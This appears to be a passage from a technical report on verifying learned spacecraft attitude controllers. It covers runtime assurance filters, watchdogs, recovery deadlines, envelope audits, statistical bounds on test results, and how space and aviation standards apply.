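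The team can also build the required warning time into the calibration. Feldman and colleagues did this by using readings from a quarter of a second before each failure rather than at the failure itself. Their missed-alarm rate therefore counts late alarms as misses. If the spacecraft needs 20 seconds to switch, the team should calibrate on readings from at least 20 seconds before it reaches the hard limit.

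Some failures give more warning than others. The Sun moves slowly and predictably, so BetterNet had several minutes to detect the coming loss of pointing. A sudden wheel reversal happens without that build-up. A warning time measured for one kind of failure should therefore not be used in the time budget for another.

### Choosing a response

After an alarm, the most useful thing to know is whether the filter's assumptions still hold. In the earlier risk example, the chance of harm outside the envelope was 0.1% when the assumptions held and 30% when they did not. A novelty score alone cannot distinguish these cases, but an estimate of wheel torque often can.

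| What the evidence indicates | Response | What the response relies on |
|---|---|---|
| A condition has left the claimed range, but the filter assumptions hold and no failure seems likely | Keep the filter active and let the network continue, perhaps at a lower speed | The filter's proof |
| The recovery deadline has expired, or failure is likely and the fallback would do better | Switch to the fallback | The conditions for which engineers verified the fallback |
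| The assumptions behind the filter or the fallback are in doubt | Enter safe mode | Whatever sensors and actuators safe mode needs |
| The spacecraft is stable but the cause is unclear | Ask the ground | A working radio and time to wait |

Continuing under the filter protects the spacecraft but may not complete the task. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery guardrails, which prevent a specific violation, from reversionary guardrails, which switch to another controller that can also finish the mission. They prefer these responses to a safe mode that effectively stops the mission.

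Safe mode typically turns the solar panels towards the Sun and contacts the ground, but the turn has its own risks. A camera that faces the same way as the panels may need a cover, and if a wheel is reversed, the satellite may turn the wrong way. A satellite like InnoCube, which can generate power while tumbling, might be safer switching its wheels off.

A spacecraft can ask the ground what to do only if it is in a state that will stay safe until the answer arrives. A satellite in low orbit may have to wait for its next pass over a ground station, and a distant probe may wait hours for a reply. The spacecraft therefore usually has to stabilise itself first.

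*Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vazquez Flores, Imrie and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) presents a method that adapts a probabilistic model during operation to situations outside an autonomous system's design domain and calculates guarantees for the new behavior. The results are preliminary, and the guarantees would depend on how well the adapted model describes the new situation.

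### Handing control back

Sinha and colleagues' framework does not allow a return to normal operation after a fault. This is a cautious default, but a single false alarm would then end the learned controller's work until someone intervened. A team that wants the spacecraft to hand control back automatically could require all of the following:

- The alarm has a known cause that has ended, such as a temporary high spin rate.
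- Every measured condition is back inside the claimed range with some margin. For example, if control passes to the fallback at 4°/s, it might return only after a minute below 3°/s.
- The current state is a starting point that the tests covered, including the wheel speeds that the fallback leaves behind.
- The network has valid inputs again. If it uses a history of recent commands, that history must not treat the fallback's commands as its own.
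- The spacecraft has not used up a fixed number of returns. After that, the ground decides.

The absence of an alarm while the fallback is in control is not enough reason to hand control back to the network. If the fallback holds the satellite nearly motionless, the estimator has very little motion to measure, so a weak wheel may seem healthy. A novelty score may also drop because the fallback has brought the satellite into familiar states, even though the fault remains. Before handing control back, the spacecraft could make a small test turn with the fallback and measure the wheel torque again. If the torque is permanently below the claimed range, the network should stay off until the team has tested it for the damaged vehicle.

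The fallback needs the same checks because it has an envelope too. In the earlier InnoCube example, a wheel already turning at 1,000 rpm could not absorb a 5°/s spin, so a fallback that uses the same wheel would fail too. The satellite would need magnetic coils or thrusters, or it would have to be allowed to tumble. The watchdog should therefore track the fallback's conditions while the network is still working well, and slow the satellite's spin or change its plan before the fallback becomes unavailable.

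## Auditing the envelope assumption

The team that builds a spacecraft's protection also chooses most of the numbers behind it, so someone else should check those numbers before flight. An independent reviewer can work in this order:

1. Trace every guarantee to its assumptions.
2. Check that the team fixed the envelope before the tests.
3. Check that training, tuning, calibration and test runs are separate.
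4. Compare the simulated faults and disturbances with flight records.
5. Look for variables that the envelope leaves out.
6. Push each assumption past its edge, alone and in combination.
7. Work out what the test counts can support.
8. Bound the probability of leaving the envelope.

### Tracing guarantees to assumptions

According to *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026), a paper on spacecraft control laws with checkable proofs, a review board wants to know both whether a design worked in simulation and why it must work. The reviewer therefore lists each guarantee, its assumptions, the number attached to each assumption, and the evidence for that number.

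*Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) has a convenient example, a filter that keeps a spacecraft's rate of turn low enough to protect its sensors. The model behind it is

rate of change of ω = J⁻¹(−ω × Jω + u) + d

where ω is the rate of turn, J the inertia, u the control torque and d an unknown disturbance.

| Assumption | What the reviewer asks |
|---|---|
| J is known | How accurately, and does it change as the spacecraft burns fuel? |
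| The torque on each axis can reach 1 N·m | Can worn wheels still deliver that? |
| d never exceeds a stated bound | Does the bound leave room for errors in J and u? |
| The filter can use ω | How large is the gyroscope error? The equation has no term for it. |

The third question is easy to overlook. If the inertia about one axis is 1 kg·m², a full torque of 1 N·m should produce 1 rad/s². If the actual inertia is 10% higher, the same torque would produce only 0.91 rad/s², so the bound on d has to cover the 0.09 difference as well as any real disturbance. A wheel at half strength would add 0.5 rad/s². A bound derived from magnetic and drag torques alone would leave out both effects.

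The reviewer then marks every assumption that more than one protection depends on. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha explain in *RSimplex* that the Simplex arrangement handles software failures well, but a physical failure can change the vehicle's dynamics so much that the original design no longer works. On a small satellite, the assumption about wheel torque is the obvious one to mark, because the network, the filter and the fallback may all depend on the same wheels.

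### Checking when the team fixed the envelope

The reviewer needs dated copies of the envelope and the definition of success, along with the date of the first scored test. A team may narrow its claim after seeing failures, but it then needs to run new tests inside the narrower range.

Suppose a controller fails in 5% of runs at every spin rate. The team divides the spin range into ten bands, makes ten runs in each and drops every band that contains a failure. On average, about six bands remain, with 60 runs and no failures. Even with no falsified data, those 60 runs seem to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 4.9%, when it is still 5% at every spin rate.

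### Checking that the runs are separate

A team divides its runs into batches for training the network, choosing between designs, calibrating thresholds and final testing. The reviewer checks the random seeds and date of each batch and looks for near-duplicates across batches. Two runs with the same fault and starting state that differ only in sensor noise belong in the same batch, because a network that has learned one will probably handle the other.

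*One Neural Operator for Re-planning Low-Thrust Cislunar Transfers after Thrust Outages* (2026) shows a better way to divide the data, by transfer rather than by outage. It describes a model trained to re-plan a spacecraft's route near the Moon after its engine cuts out, and reports results on 30 transfers that the model had not seen. Splitting by outage could have put the same transfer in both the training and test sets, with only a slightly different interruption.

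The most direct check is for the reviewer to generate new runs. If the controller succeeded in 196 of the team's 200 test runs but only 186 of the reviewer's 200, a difference that large would rarely arise by chance. The team may have tuned the design on its own test set, or the team and the reviewer may have generated their runs with different settings.

### Comparing simulated faults with flight records

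In the engine-outage study, 217 of the 750 test outages (29%) left no way to arrive on time. The figure is 17% when each type of outage is weighted by how often it is expected in flight. The two figures differ only in the mix of outages, not in the spacecraft or the model. A reviewer who sees a single overall success rate should ask for the rate in each fault class and weight those rates by flight frequency.

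Uniform sampling strongly affects which faults a test covers. *Perron-Frobenius Contractive Operator Matching for Data-Driven Reachable Fault Identification and Recovery* (2026) tests a simulated spacecraft with four reaction wheels on 25 faults, each defined by four numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If each number is the share of torque that one wheel loses, only about 0.4% of such faults leave at least three wheels within 10% of full strength. A fault in a single wheel is probably the most common case in flight, but most sets of 25 faults drawn this way would not include one.

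Even a few flight records can be evidence against a simulator's fault distribution. Suppose the simulator makes half of all wheel faults severe, but 10 of the 12 faults in the fleet's records were severe. If the true split were fifty-fifty, 10 or more of 12 faults would be severe only about 2% of the time. Twelve records can't confirm a distribution, however, because a fault class that never appears among them could still make up 22% of all faults.

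The records are also biased, because a spacecraft that fails suddenly may send no telemetry about the cause. If flight data are too scarce, the reviewer can ask for hardware data. As Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues describe, a satellite mock-up on an air bearing turns with very little friction, so its real wheels can reveal faults that the simulated wheels lack.

### Looking for missing variables

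A variable missing from the simulator is usually also missing from the envelope, the calibration data and the tests. Hazard analysis can reveal such a variable because it starts from possible losses rather than the simulator's settings.

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, analyse a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies an aircraft into formation with a piloted one. A safety filter would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a set area. Their method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), covers design errors, human decisions and bad interactions between working parts, as well as broken components. For a satellite, it would go as follows:

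1. List the unacceptable losses, such as a burnt-out camera, and the hazards that lead to them, such as pointing the camera at the Sun.
2. Draw a diagram of everything that gives commands, including ground operators, with the feedback each one receives.
3. Take each command and feedback signal in turn. Ask whether it could do harm in the wrong context, by its absence, by lasting too long or too short a time, or by coming too early or too late.
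4. Write down how each of these could happen, and what requirement would prevent it.

The table applies the third step to a filter's braking command. The examples are illustrative.

| How braking becomes unsafe | Possible cause | Variable to add to the envelope or filter assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The filter brakes in the wrong context | A wheel is wired backwards, so braking speeds up the turn | Actuator direction |
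| The filter does not brake | Old orbit data put the Sun in the wrong place | Age of the orbit data |
| Braking lasts too long | The gyroscope repeats an old reading after the turn has stopped | Age of each sensor reading |
| Braking starts too late | The processor is busy compressing images | Processor load |

The formation test also has written operating assumptions, including daylight, clear weather, a range of altitudes and a lead aircraft that stays close to a planned manoeuvre. An engineer who listed only the properties of the controlled aircraft could easily miss the assumption about the lead aircraft. For a docking spacecraft, the equivalent is how fast its target tumbles.

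InnoCube's late reduction in permitted wheel acceleration shows why the diagram should include people. A reviewer following the diagram would ask who tells the filter's designers when a wheel limit changes.

STPA depends on what the analysts think of, so it cannot prove that the list is complete. The reviewer should therefore write a separate list before reading the team's.

### Pushing assumptions past their edges

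The reviewer next varies one condition at a time until the network, the filter and the watchdog have each failed. Here is an invented result for a filter designed to cope with 80% wheel torque:

| Wheel torque delivered | Network reaches its target | Filter keeps the camera safe | Watchdog raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 80% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 60% | Yes | No | No |
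| 40% | No | No | Yes |

The row at 60% matters most. The network still performs well there, so operators would see nothing wrong, but a single bad command could now point the camera at the Sun. An alarm at 70% would warn them of this danger. The values in the filter column have to come from runs with deliberately hostile commands, because a network that performs well rarely triggers the filter.

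The fallback also needs to be tested by deliberately triggering it. *AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) reports that its numerical fallback did not activate during the nominal phases of its experiments. That reflects well on the main controller, but those phases provide no evidence that the fallback works.

The reviewer should also ask what "beyond training" means. The 25 faults in the four-wheel study were not among the faults used in training, but they came from the same range of 0 to 1. Good results on them show that the method can interpolate between known faults, which is easier than handling a fault worse than any used in training.

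The reviewer should next test combinations, pairing each actuator fault with a sensor error, a delay and a second actuator fault. Fesq writes in *Simulating Fault Protection and GNC Interactions for System-Level Behavior Assessments*, a summary of work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, that spacecraft fault protection has traditionally been able to tolerate only one fault at a time, although spare components often help with more.

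This takes many runs. Showing a success rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence takes 59 runs without a failure at each setting. With nine conditions at five values each, varying one condition at a time takes 2,655 runs, and covering every pair takes 53,100. A simulator can manage that many, but for hardware tests the reviewer has to choose the few combinations that looked worst in simulation.

### What the test counts support

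If a system fails with probability p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

and this is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Runs, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

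AFRL ran eight hardware-in-the-loop tests and ten processor-in-the-loop tests. Upper bounds on the failure rate that assume no failures in those runs would apply only if every run had passed with the final design. The ten processor runs led the team to lower the command rate, so any run before that change tested a different system. One failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound from 1.0% to 1.6%.

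The runs also have to be independent. If the 750 engine outages all came from the 30 test transfers, each transfer supplied about 25 related cases, and the 750 outages provide less information than 750 independent ones would.

To test a claim that a recovery deadline has 95% coverage, the reviewer keeps the deadline fixed, makes new runs and counts how many miss it. The conclusions below apply to a deadline calibrated on 199 runs and checked on 200 new ones.

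| Missed deadlines in 200 runs | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | This deadline covers at least 95% of runs, with 95% confidence |
| 5–15 | The test does not settle it |
| 16–18 | This deadline probably covers less than 95%, but an honest calibration could have produced it |
| 19 or more | Something is probably wrong with the calibration |

The last two rows differ because the conformal guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. About 11% of correctly performed calibrations would lead to 16 or more misses, and 4% would lead to 19 or more.

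Two hundred runs is a small sample for this purpose. A deadline with true coverage of 97% has only a 28% chance of reaching the top row. With 1,000 fresh runs, the team could allow 38 misses, and the same deadline would pass about 94% of the time.

These fresh runs all come from the same simulator as the calibration runs, so they can reveal a mistake in the calibration but not a difference between the simulator and space.

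### Bounding the probability of leaving the envelope

The total-risk bound depends on q, the probability that an episode leaves the envelope. The same formula gives an upper bound on q from flight records, but that bound is usually weak. In the earlier example, a team with no evidence about what happens after an exit had to keep q below 0.094%. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 3,200 episodes without an exit. If each spacecraft has three faults in its lifetime, collecting that many episodes would take more than a thousand spacecraft.

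One of InnoCube's 13 manoeuvres in December 2025 began outside the range of starting spins used in training. If that range were the claimed envelope, the estimated exit rate would be 8%, with an upper bound of 32%. The count also depends on which conditions the envelope lists. If it had included the simulator's assumption that the wheels respond to every command, more of the 13 manoeuvres would probably have counted as exits.

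Some exits depend on time instead of the number of manoeuvres. If a fleet has flown for T spacecraft-years without an exit, the upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/T. For 40 spacecraft-years, that is 0.075 exits a year, or up to a 20% chance of an exit during a three-year mission. If the fleet had two exits in those 40 spacecraft-years, the upper bound on that chance would rise to 38%.

Two corrections usually make the bound worse:

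- Episodes on one spacecraft may share a cause. Forty spacecraft with ten clean episodes each seem to provide 400 trials and a bound of 0.75% per episode. If exits come from manufacturing defects, there are really 40 trials, and up to 7.2% of spacecraft could have such a defect.
- Some exits go unnoticed. If the watchdog detects only half of them, a bound based on its alarms has to double.

More simulation cannot replace these records, because the team's settings determine how often a simulated spacecraft leaves the envelope. If the team draws every condition from inside the envelope, even a million runs will show no exits. A wider distribution will produce some, but the team still chooses how often. Simulation can estimate what happens after an exit, such as how often the network maintains control at 60% wheel torque. Estimates of how often torque falls to 60% have to come from flight records,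 life tests on real wheels or openly stated judgement.

Larger programmes face the same shortage of data. The CNN report *Unanimous vote in key risk assessment has moon mission crew barreling toward* (Wattles, 2026) describes how NASA managers declined to give a probability of losing the crew before Artemis II, a flight around the Moon. Its rocket had flown only once. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said of such figures, "I'm not sure we understand what they mean in reality". One flight without a loss gives an upper bound of 95% on the probability of loss, which is of little use. For a learned controller, the reviewer should still report the bound, because a blank entry for q is easy to read as zero.

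### Applying the procedure to the recovery-deadline certificate

The recovery deadline in AMPLE-GNC is a good test of the procedure because the mathematics of conformal calibration is sound and the open questions all concern the data. Shojaei is the sole author, so one person apparently chose the fault ranges, trained the controller, defined recovery and calibrated the deadline. This is not improper, but no second person had to agree that the faults were realistic. The abstract does not mention flight records as a source for the faults.

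Calibration and test runs are exchangeable if they are random draws from the same simulator, but flight faults may not be exchangeable with those runs. Wang and Goel (2026) note in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* that shifts in the mix of inputs often break exchangeability in practice. A more basic problem is that real faults may not belong to either of the classes the deadline covers. InnoCube's unresponsive wheels, for example, had neither a sign fault nor a gain fault, so a deadline calibrated on those two classes would have no stated coverage for them.

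Shojaei's own results suggest that the guarantee would not hold outside the training range. The recovery rate was at least 94.4% inside that range and at most 67% outside it, so the total variation distance between the two sets of outcomes is at least 0.27, whatever deadline the spacecraft uses. This comparison is slightly unfair because the 67% figure comes from the retrained controller, which would need its own deadline.

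The claim that the shield still catches failures to recover also needs a count of those failures. If the 94.5% autonomy figure means that the fallback took over in 5.5% of runs, 100 runs would include five or six takeovers. If six runs failed to recover and the shield caught them all, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 39%. With 55 failures in 1,000 runs, all caught, the bound would be 5.3%.

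Some of this work is more careful than a typical simulation study. Shojaei reports the poor results beyond the training range alongside the good ones. Shojaei also retested the system's language model, which turns instructions into plans, after removing leaked examples, and reported only 38% exact matches on unfamiliar phrasing. The reviewer should ask whether the deadline's calibration runs went through a similar check. Anyone with the files can repeat the Kind 2 check of the shield's predictor.

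Performance stayed flat for star-tracker noise up to 0.005, the highest level tested, so the test doesn't show how much noise it takes to degrade performance. The results also come from a single-author simulation preprint, which doesn't establish whether anyone else can reproduce them, whether the simulated actuators behave like real ones, whether the software runs fast enough on a flight processor, or whether the fallback works on hardware.

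*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) labels a comparable guarantee more plainly, calling it "model-conditional" because it holds only if the model's predictions are well calibrated. The system first tries to recover from a hidden change in its dynamics, then calculates a lower bound on its future score. For 95% confidence, the bound is the predicted mean minus 4.36 standard deviations. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, the bound is about 78, so a task that needs 80 goes to the fallback. AMPLE-GNC's deadline should be labeled in a similar way, as "conditional on the simulator's faults".

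A mission could still use the deadline as a reasonable time to wait, as long as a separately verified hard limit protects the spacecraft. It should not use the 95% figure in its risk calculation until the faults used to derive it have some connection to flight.

### When to reopen the audit

An audit applies to one version of the spacecraft in one set of conditions. These changes should reopen it:

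| Change | What is in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the network | Performance tests, recovery deadline, watchdog and any margin calibrated with the old network | All four, on fresh runs |
| Software update | Timing, actuator limits, sensor corrections | The trace of assumptions, then timing tests |
| Ageing actuators | Torque in the envelope and the filter's proof | Torque measurements and the stopping calculation |
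| New orbit | Disturbances, Sun angles, temperature, communication delays | The comparison with flight conditions, then any test outside its old range |
| Observed exit | The estimate of q, and perhaps the list of variables | The hazard analysis and the bound on q |

Retraining the controller can invalidate the filter's margin as well as the test results, through the controller-driven shift that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe. A controller that adapts to faults without changing its weights has not been retrained, but one that updates its weights in flight is retraining continually. Changing a few gains in a conventional fallback can matter too. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* notes that a change can improve a control law's performance but invalidate its proof.

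Ageing is gradual, so the team needs to decide in advance how much of it will trigger a new audit. If the envelope allows wheel torque to fall to 80% of its initial value, the team might reopen the audit at 90%. A wheel that loses two percentage points a year would reach 90% after five years and leave the envelope about five years later.

The effect of a new orbit can be easy to miss when the spacecraft stays the same. Moving from 600 km to 400 km strengthens the Earth's magnetic field by about 9% but can multiply air drag by ten or more. A new task can have an even larger effect. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* points out that using Abate and colleagues' filter during satellite capture would require models of contact and momentum, and a recovery manoeuvre validated for that case.

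The team should reopen the audit after any exit from the envelope, even if the network performed well, because the exit shows that the in-envelope assumption was false at least once. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues recommend feeding flight results back into the simulators. A corrected simulator produces different calibration runs, so the team has to recalculate every threshold derived from the old simulator.

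Statistical monitors can help decide when a gradual change is serious. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes one that adapts to mild shifts and raises an alarm for harmful ones. The monitor also tries to tell whether the inputs have moved far outside the earlier data or the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. On a spacecraft, a new orbit might cause the first kind of change, and a worn wheel might cause the second.

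*Drift-to-Action Controllers* uses a small number of recent cases with known outcomes to maintain an upper bound on the current risk. While the bound is below a chosen limit, the system makes corrections that take few resources, such as recalibration. Above the limit, the system hands over control and may go back to an earlier version or retrain. A satellite team could apply the same idea to its last 30 turns. The simple upper bound is 9.5% with no failures and 14.9% with one, so under a 10% limit a single failure would reopen the audit. A team that checks after every turn needs a stricter bound, because repeated checks give a poor controller more chances to pass by luck.

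## Presenting the case for approval

An audit supplies evidence, and the person or organisation responsible for the mission usually decides whether to fly. At NASA, a programme or project manager formally accepts a safety risk after independent engineering and safety authorities have agreed and anyone exposed to it has consented. A company that owns its satellite largely decides for itself, although insurers, launch providers and licensing authorities can set conditions.

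An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, has to show an authority, such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), that its design meets published requirements. The resulting type certificate covers every aircraft built to that design. *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?* (Rushby, 2008) describes how applicants traditionally follow a prescribed method and deliver prescribed documents. This suits fields that change slowly better than it suits new methods such as neural networks.

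A spacecraft manager therefore has more freedom to accept an unusual controller, as InnoCube's flight without a mathematical certificate shows. But a decision to accept one covers only one vehicle and one mission, and the person judging the evidence may be under pressure to launch.

### The rules and whom they bind

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a joint effort of the European Space Agency (ESA), national agencies and industry, published its *Machine learning handbook* in 2024 to guide spacecraft projects. ECSS explains that its software quality requirements suit deterministic control algorithms, not learning systems. ESA and other space agencies had not yet finished AI standards, so each project had to define its own.

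ECSS's *Space engineering* page still listed the handbook as active in August 2026. A chart from ECSS (2025) also lists a new standard, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, on engineering and verifying machine learning software. ECSS standards generally bind a project through its contract, so a team should check whether its contract includes this one. A separate ESA project on verification could extend the handbook, but its test cases are anomaly detection, vision-based navigation and Earth observation, not control laws.

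NASA projects must follow the agency's general software requirements, NPR 7150.2, and its software assurance and safety standard, NASA-STD-8739.8. The 2022 revision of NPR 7150.2 requires tests of safety-critical software to exercise the conditions and decisions in the code. These tests, like the similar ones required in aviation, reveal little about how a network will behave.

EASA has published guidance on learning assurance, the evidence that training has produced a model that works as intended. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) lists objectives from the 2021 edition, and one is for applicants to record the input space and operating parameters that determine their choice of training, validation and test data. The paper's example, a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, shows why this is useful. The network's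 training runs followed typical routes down the runway, so they did not cover an aircraft that enters halfway along.

That edition covers AI that assists people, whereas a network that drives a satellite's wheels is closer to EASA's highest level of autonomy. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a company's paper about its own AI system, cites newer EASA publications from 2024 and 2026, so a team should work from the latest text.

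SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, are preparing a joint process standard, ED-324 or ARP6983. In August 2025 slides, they gave June 2026 as the target for publication (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE also invited comments on the draft in *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Grosvenor and colleagues still describe the standard as in development.

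ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) is the document that deals most directly with runtime assurance. ASTM lists it as active and wrote it with unmanned aircraft in mind.

| Document | What it asks about the envelope | Does it bind a spacecraft project? |
|---|---|---|
| ECSS handbook | Define the operating conditions and check that the data represent them | No, it is guidance |
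| NASA software requirements | General hazard and test requirements, not written around a network's envelope | Yes, for NASA projects |
| EASA guidance | Record the input space and operating parameters behind the data | No, it is for aviation |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Not settled until publication | No, it is an aviation draft |
| ASTM practice | Calculate where the RTA works, and use it only there | Only if the project adopts it |

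### How ECSS grades the controller and its protection

The ECSS handbook grades software from A, the most critical, to D. The grade depends on what could happen if the software's function fails and whether something else would limit the damage. That safeguard, called a "compensating provision", can be hardware, software or an operating procedure.

| Worst result of a failure | Controller without protection | Controller with protection | Software that provides the protection |
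|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, such as loss of life | A | B | A |
| Loss of the mission | B | C | B |
| Major loss of mission performance | C | D | C |

Adding a safety filter lowers the controller's category by one, but the filter takes the category the controller would have had without it. The handbook excludes category A, so a learned controller for docking with a crewed station could come under its guidance only with adequate protection. Any software in that protection would have to meet the category A requirements.

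Under the same rule, a learned watchdog that forms part of the protection takes the higher grade. ECSS also advises teams, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML." BetterNet is itself a fitted model, so under this advice it could provide extra warning, but the safety case should not depend on it.

### RTA coverage under the ASTM practice

ASTM defines coverage as the set of conditions in which both the monitoring and the recovery have enough evidence behind them:

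RTA coverage = (conditions where a recovery function works) ∩ (conditions where a monitor works)

Suppose engineers have verified the fallback for spins up to 8°/s with at least 80% wheel torque, and the monitor for spins up to 6°/s with at least 50% torque. Runtime assurance then covers only the conditions where both have been verified, which are spins up to 6°/s with at least 80% torque. If the launcher might release the satellite at 7°/s, the learned controller has to stay off until something else slows the spin to 6°/s or less.

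The practice requires designers to use runtime assurance only within the conditions it covers, so they still need to predict flight conditions. The safety claim depends less on the controller staying inside its operating envelope, but it now depends on flight conditions staying within the runtime assurance coverage.

### A worked assurance argument

Rushby recommends a safety case that states its claims, the evidence for each claim, and the reasoning that connects them. In symbols,

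A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ C

means that system S satisfies claim C if assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold. Rushby suggests monitoring these assumptions in flight. Monitoring the system's detailed requirements is less useful, because a system in a bad state may still satisfy most of them. Some assumptions are hard to monitor, however, because no sensor readily detects when they fail.

This example uses invented figures for a satellite with a camera that must not point at the Sun. The satellite's team wants to fly a learned controller in a 90-day trial. The top-level claim in the team's case is that the chance of the camera pointing into the forbidden zone around the Sun during the trial is at most 0.5%.

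| Supporting claim | Evidence | Owner | Expires when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller: completes at least 95% of turns inside its envelope | Tests with fixed weights, including edges and combinations, and some hardware runs | Controller lead | The network, the envelope or the mix of turns changes |
| Filter: keeps the camera out of the zone whatever the network commands, while the filter assumptions hold | A checked proof, timing tests with hostile commands, and torque measurements | Flight software lead | Wheel torque drops below 80%, or the software changes |
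| Calibration: at least 95% of the listed faults end in recovery by the deadline | 999 calibration runs and 1,000 fresh runs to check them | Simulation lead | The network, filter or simulator changes |
| Watchdog: misses at most 5% of the wheel faults that would break the filter assumptions | Simulated faults, hardware runs with a weakened wheel, and a count of false alarms | Fault protection lead | The network, sensors or alarm threshold changes |
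| In-envelope assumption: the chance of leaving the controller envelope during the trial is at most 2.5% | 40 spacecraft-years of records from similar satellites, with no exits | Operations lead | An exit occurs, the orbit or task changes, or 90 days pass |

To connect these claims to the top one, the team uses the earlier bound on total risk. It runs 2,046 simulated trials inside the envelope and 39 that start with an exit, all with the filter and watchdog active. None of them breaks the Sun rule. The resulting upper bounds on the chance of harm are 0.2% inside the envelope and 10% after an exit, so

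total risk ≤ 0.2% + 2.5% × 10% = 0.45%

Each of the three bounds has 98.3% confidence, which gives at least 95% confidence that all three are correct. If the team used 95% for each, it could guarantee only 85% confidence in all three together.

The result is just under the limit, so a reviewer should check how sensitive it is to the assumptions behind it. If half of all past exits went unnoticed, the 2.5% would double and the total would rise to about 0.7%. Without evidence about what happens after an exit, the total would be 2.7%. The two simulation bounds also assume that the simulated faults resemble real ones and occur in realistic proportions.

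The controller and calibration claims are not separate terms in this sum. They mainly support a second top claim, that the trial will produce useful observations. The team should state this second claim separately, because a satellite that kept its camera safe by never finishing a turn would still satisfy the first top claim.

Whoever is responsible for the assumption that the learned controller stays inside its operating envelope needs access to the telemetry and the authority to switch the controller off. The operations lead is a better choice than the controller's developer, who has more reason to play down a departure from the envelope. If the assumption expires, a conventional controller should fly the satellite until the manager who accepted the original risk approves a renewal.

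Some conditions are hard to check in flight, so the claim should also expire if a scheduled check is late. For example, if the envelope limits the gyroscope's remaining offset, the owner might have to use a star tracker every week to confirm that the offset is within the limit.

A change in the mix of conditions can invalidate the controller claim even if the spacecraft never leaves the operating envelope. ECSS warns that a model can perform worse when conditions it handles less well become more common, even though every input stays within the tested range. Suppose the network completes 99% of turns that start below 3°/s and 90% of faster ones. If 10% of turns are fast, it completes 98.1% overall. If a new observing schedule raises that share to 60%, it completes only 93.6%, below the claimed 95%.

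### How much verification RTA can replace

If a verified filter can override every dangerous command, a team might reasonably ask why it should verify the network at all. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a safety mechanism is generally easier to verify than the main controller because it does not have to pursue the mission's goals. Verifying it also does not become harder as the main controller grows more complex. ASTM adds that a team can upgrade the unverified function after the initial approval with fewer changes to that approval.

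This argument is largely right for a narrow safety rule because, within its coverage, the runtime assurance (RTA) filter can provide the safety proof that the network lacks. But the team still has to test whether the network performs its task and whether the RTA is independent enough to work when the network fails.

The network and the filter can fail together if they share sensors or models. A faulty gyroscope, for example, can give both bad data. Suppose the network issues a dangerous command in 1% of turns and the filter fails in 0.1%. If these failures are independent, both happen in one turn in 100,000. If a gyroscope fault also makes both fail in one turn in 10,000, the total risk is about eleven times as high, and improving the network would barely reduce it.

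The usual reply is to separate the learned controller from the fallback. For category B applications, ECSS advises hardware that limits shared power supplies, memory and data connections. ASTM requires an input manager, which checks sensor data before the monitor and fallback use them. It can reject impossible values and compare sensors, but it may miss a small constant gyroscope offset unless the spacecraft has a second sensor. Separate computers also don't help if both controllers use the same weak wheel.

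The switching logic can fail too. Rushby describes an Airbus A340 flight in February 2005 that landed at Amsterdam after two engines lost power and the crew found some fuel tanks critically low. Two computers managed the fuel, and the healthier one was supposed to control the output. Both had faults, and the system chose the one that could not send its output. Further backups stayed off because the computers did not report that both had failed. ASTM requires designers to detect and handle failures in the RTA itself. Their tests should include partial failures like these.

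A runtime assurance filter that intervenes often can keep a spacecraft safe but cause its mission to fail. Suppose a servicing spacecraft has fuel for three docking attempts and the filter ends 40% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, all three fail in 6.4% of missions. If the cause is permanent, such as a client spacecraft heavier than any the controller was trained on, the first failure makes the others almost certain, and that share could approach 40%.

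The ECSS severity scale puts loss of the mission just below catastrophe. A fallback that moves the servicer away compensates for a possible collision, but not for a failure to dock. On a strict reading, the controller would therefore stay in category B for the docking task, even with a perfect collision filter.

Supporters of RTA can reply that the network only needs to be reliable enough for the mission, which is easier to show than an extremely low accident rate. That is fair, but the team still has to test the final network and filter together to measure how often the filter intervenes. ASTM also says designers should set an acceptable false-alarm rate, prevent rapid switching and not use RTA to make up for a poor main function.

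Better training can reduce interventions. ECSS suggests penalising outputs according to their distance from the safety limits. This might have helped the STARS networks that came to depend on the RTA. He and Schumann propose that the monitor first try a second network that performs better in the current conditions and use the verified fallback only if neither network is suitable.

The F-16's collision-avoidance system can use a standard fallback, levelling the wings and pulling up, because climbing away from the ground is usually safe. A servicing spacecraft beside a tumbling client satellite has no such standard manoeuvre. It may need to predict where the client's solar panels will be and account for orbital motion as it retreats. ECSS warns that a system can pass through other unsafe states as it moves from an unsafe state to the backup's safe state. Verifying this fallback might be nearly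 as hard as verifying the main controller.

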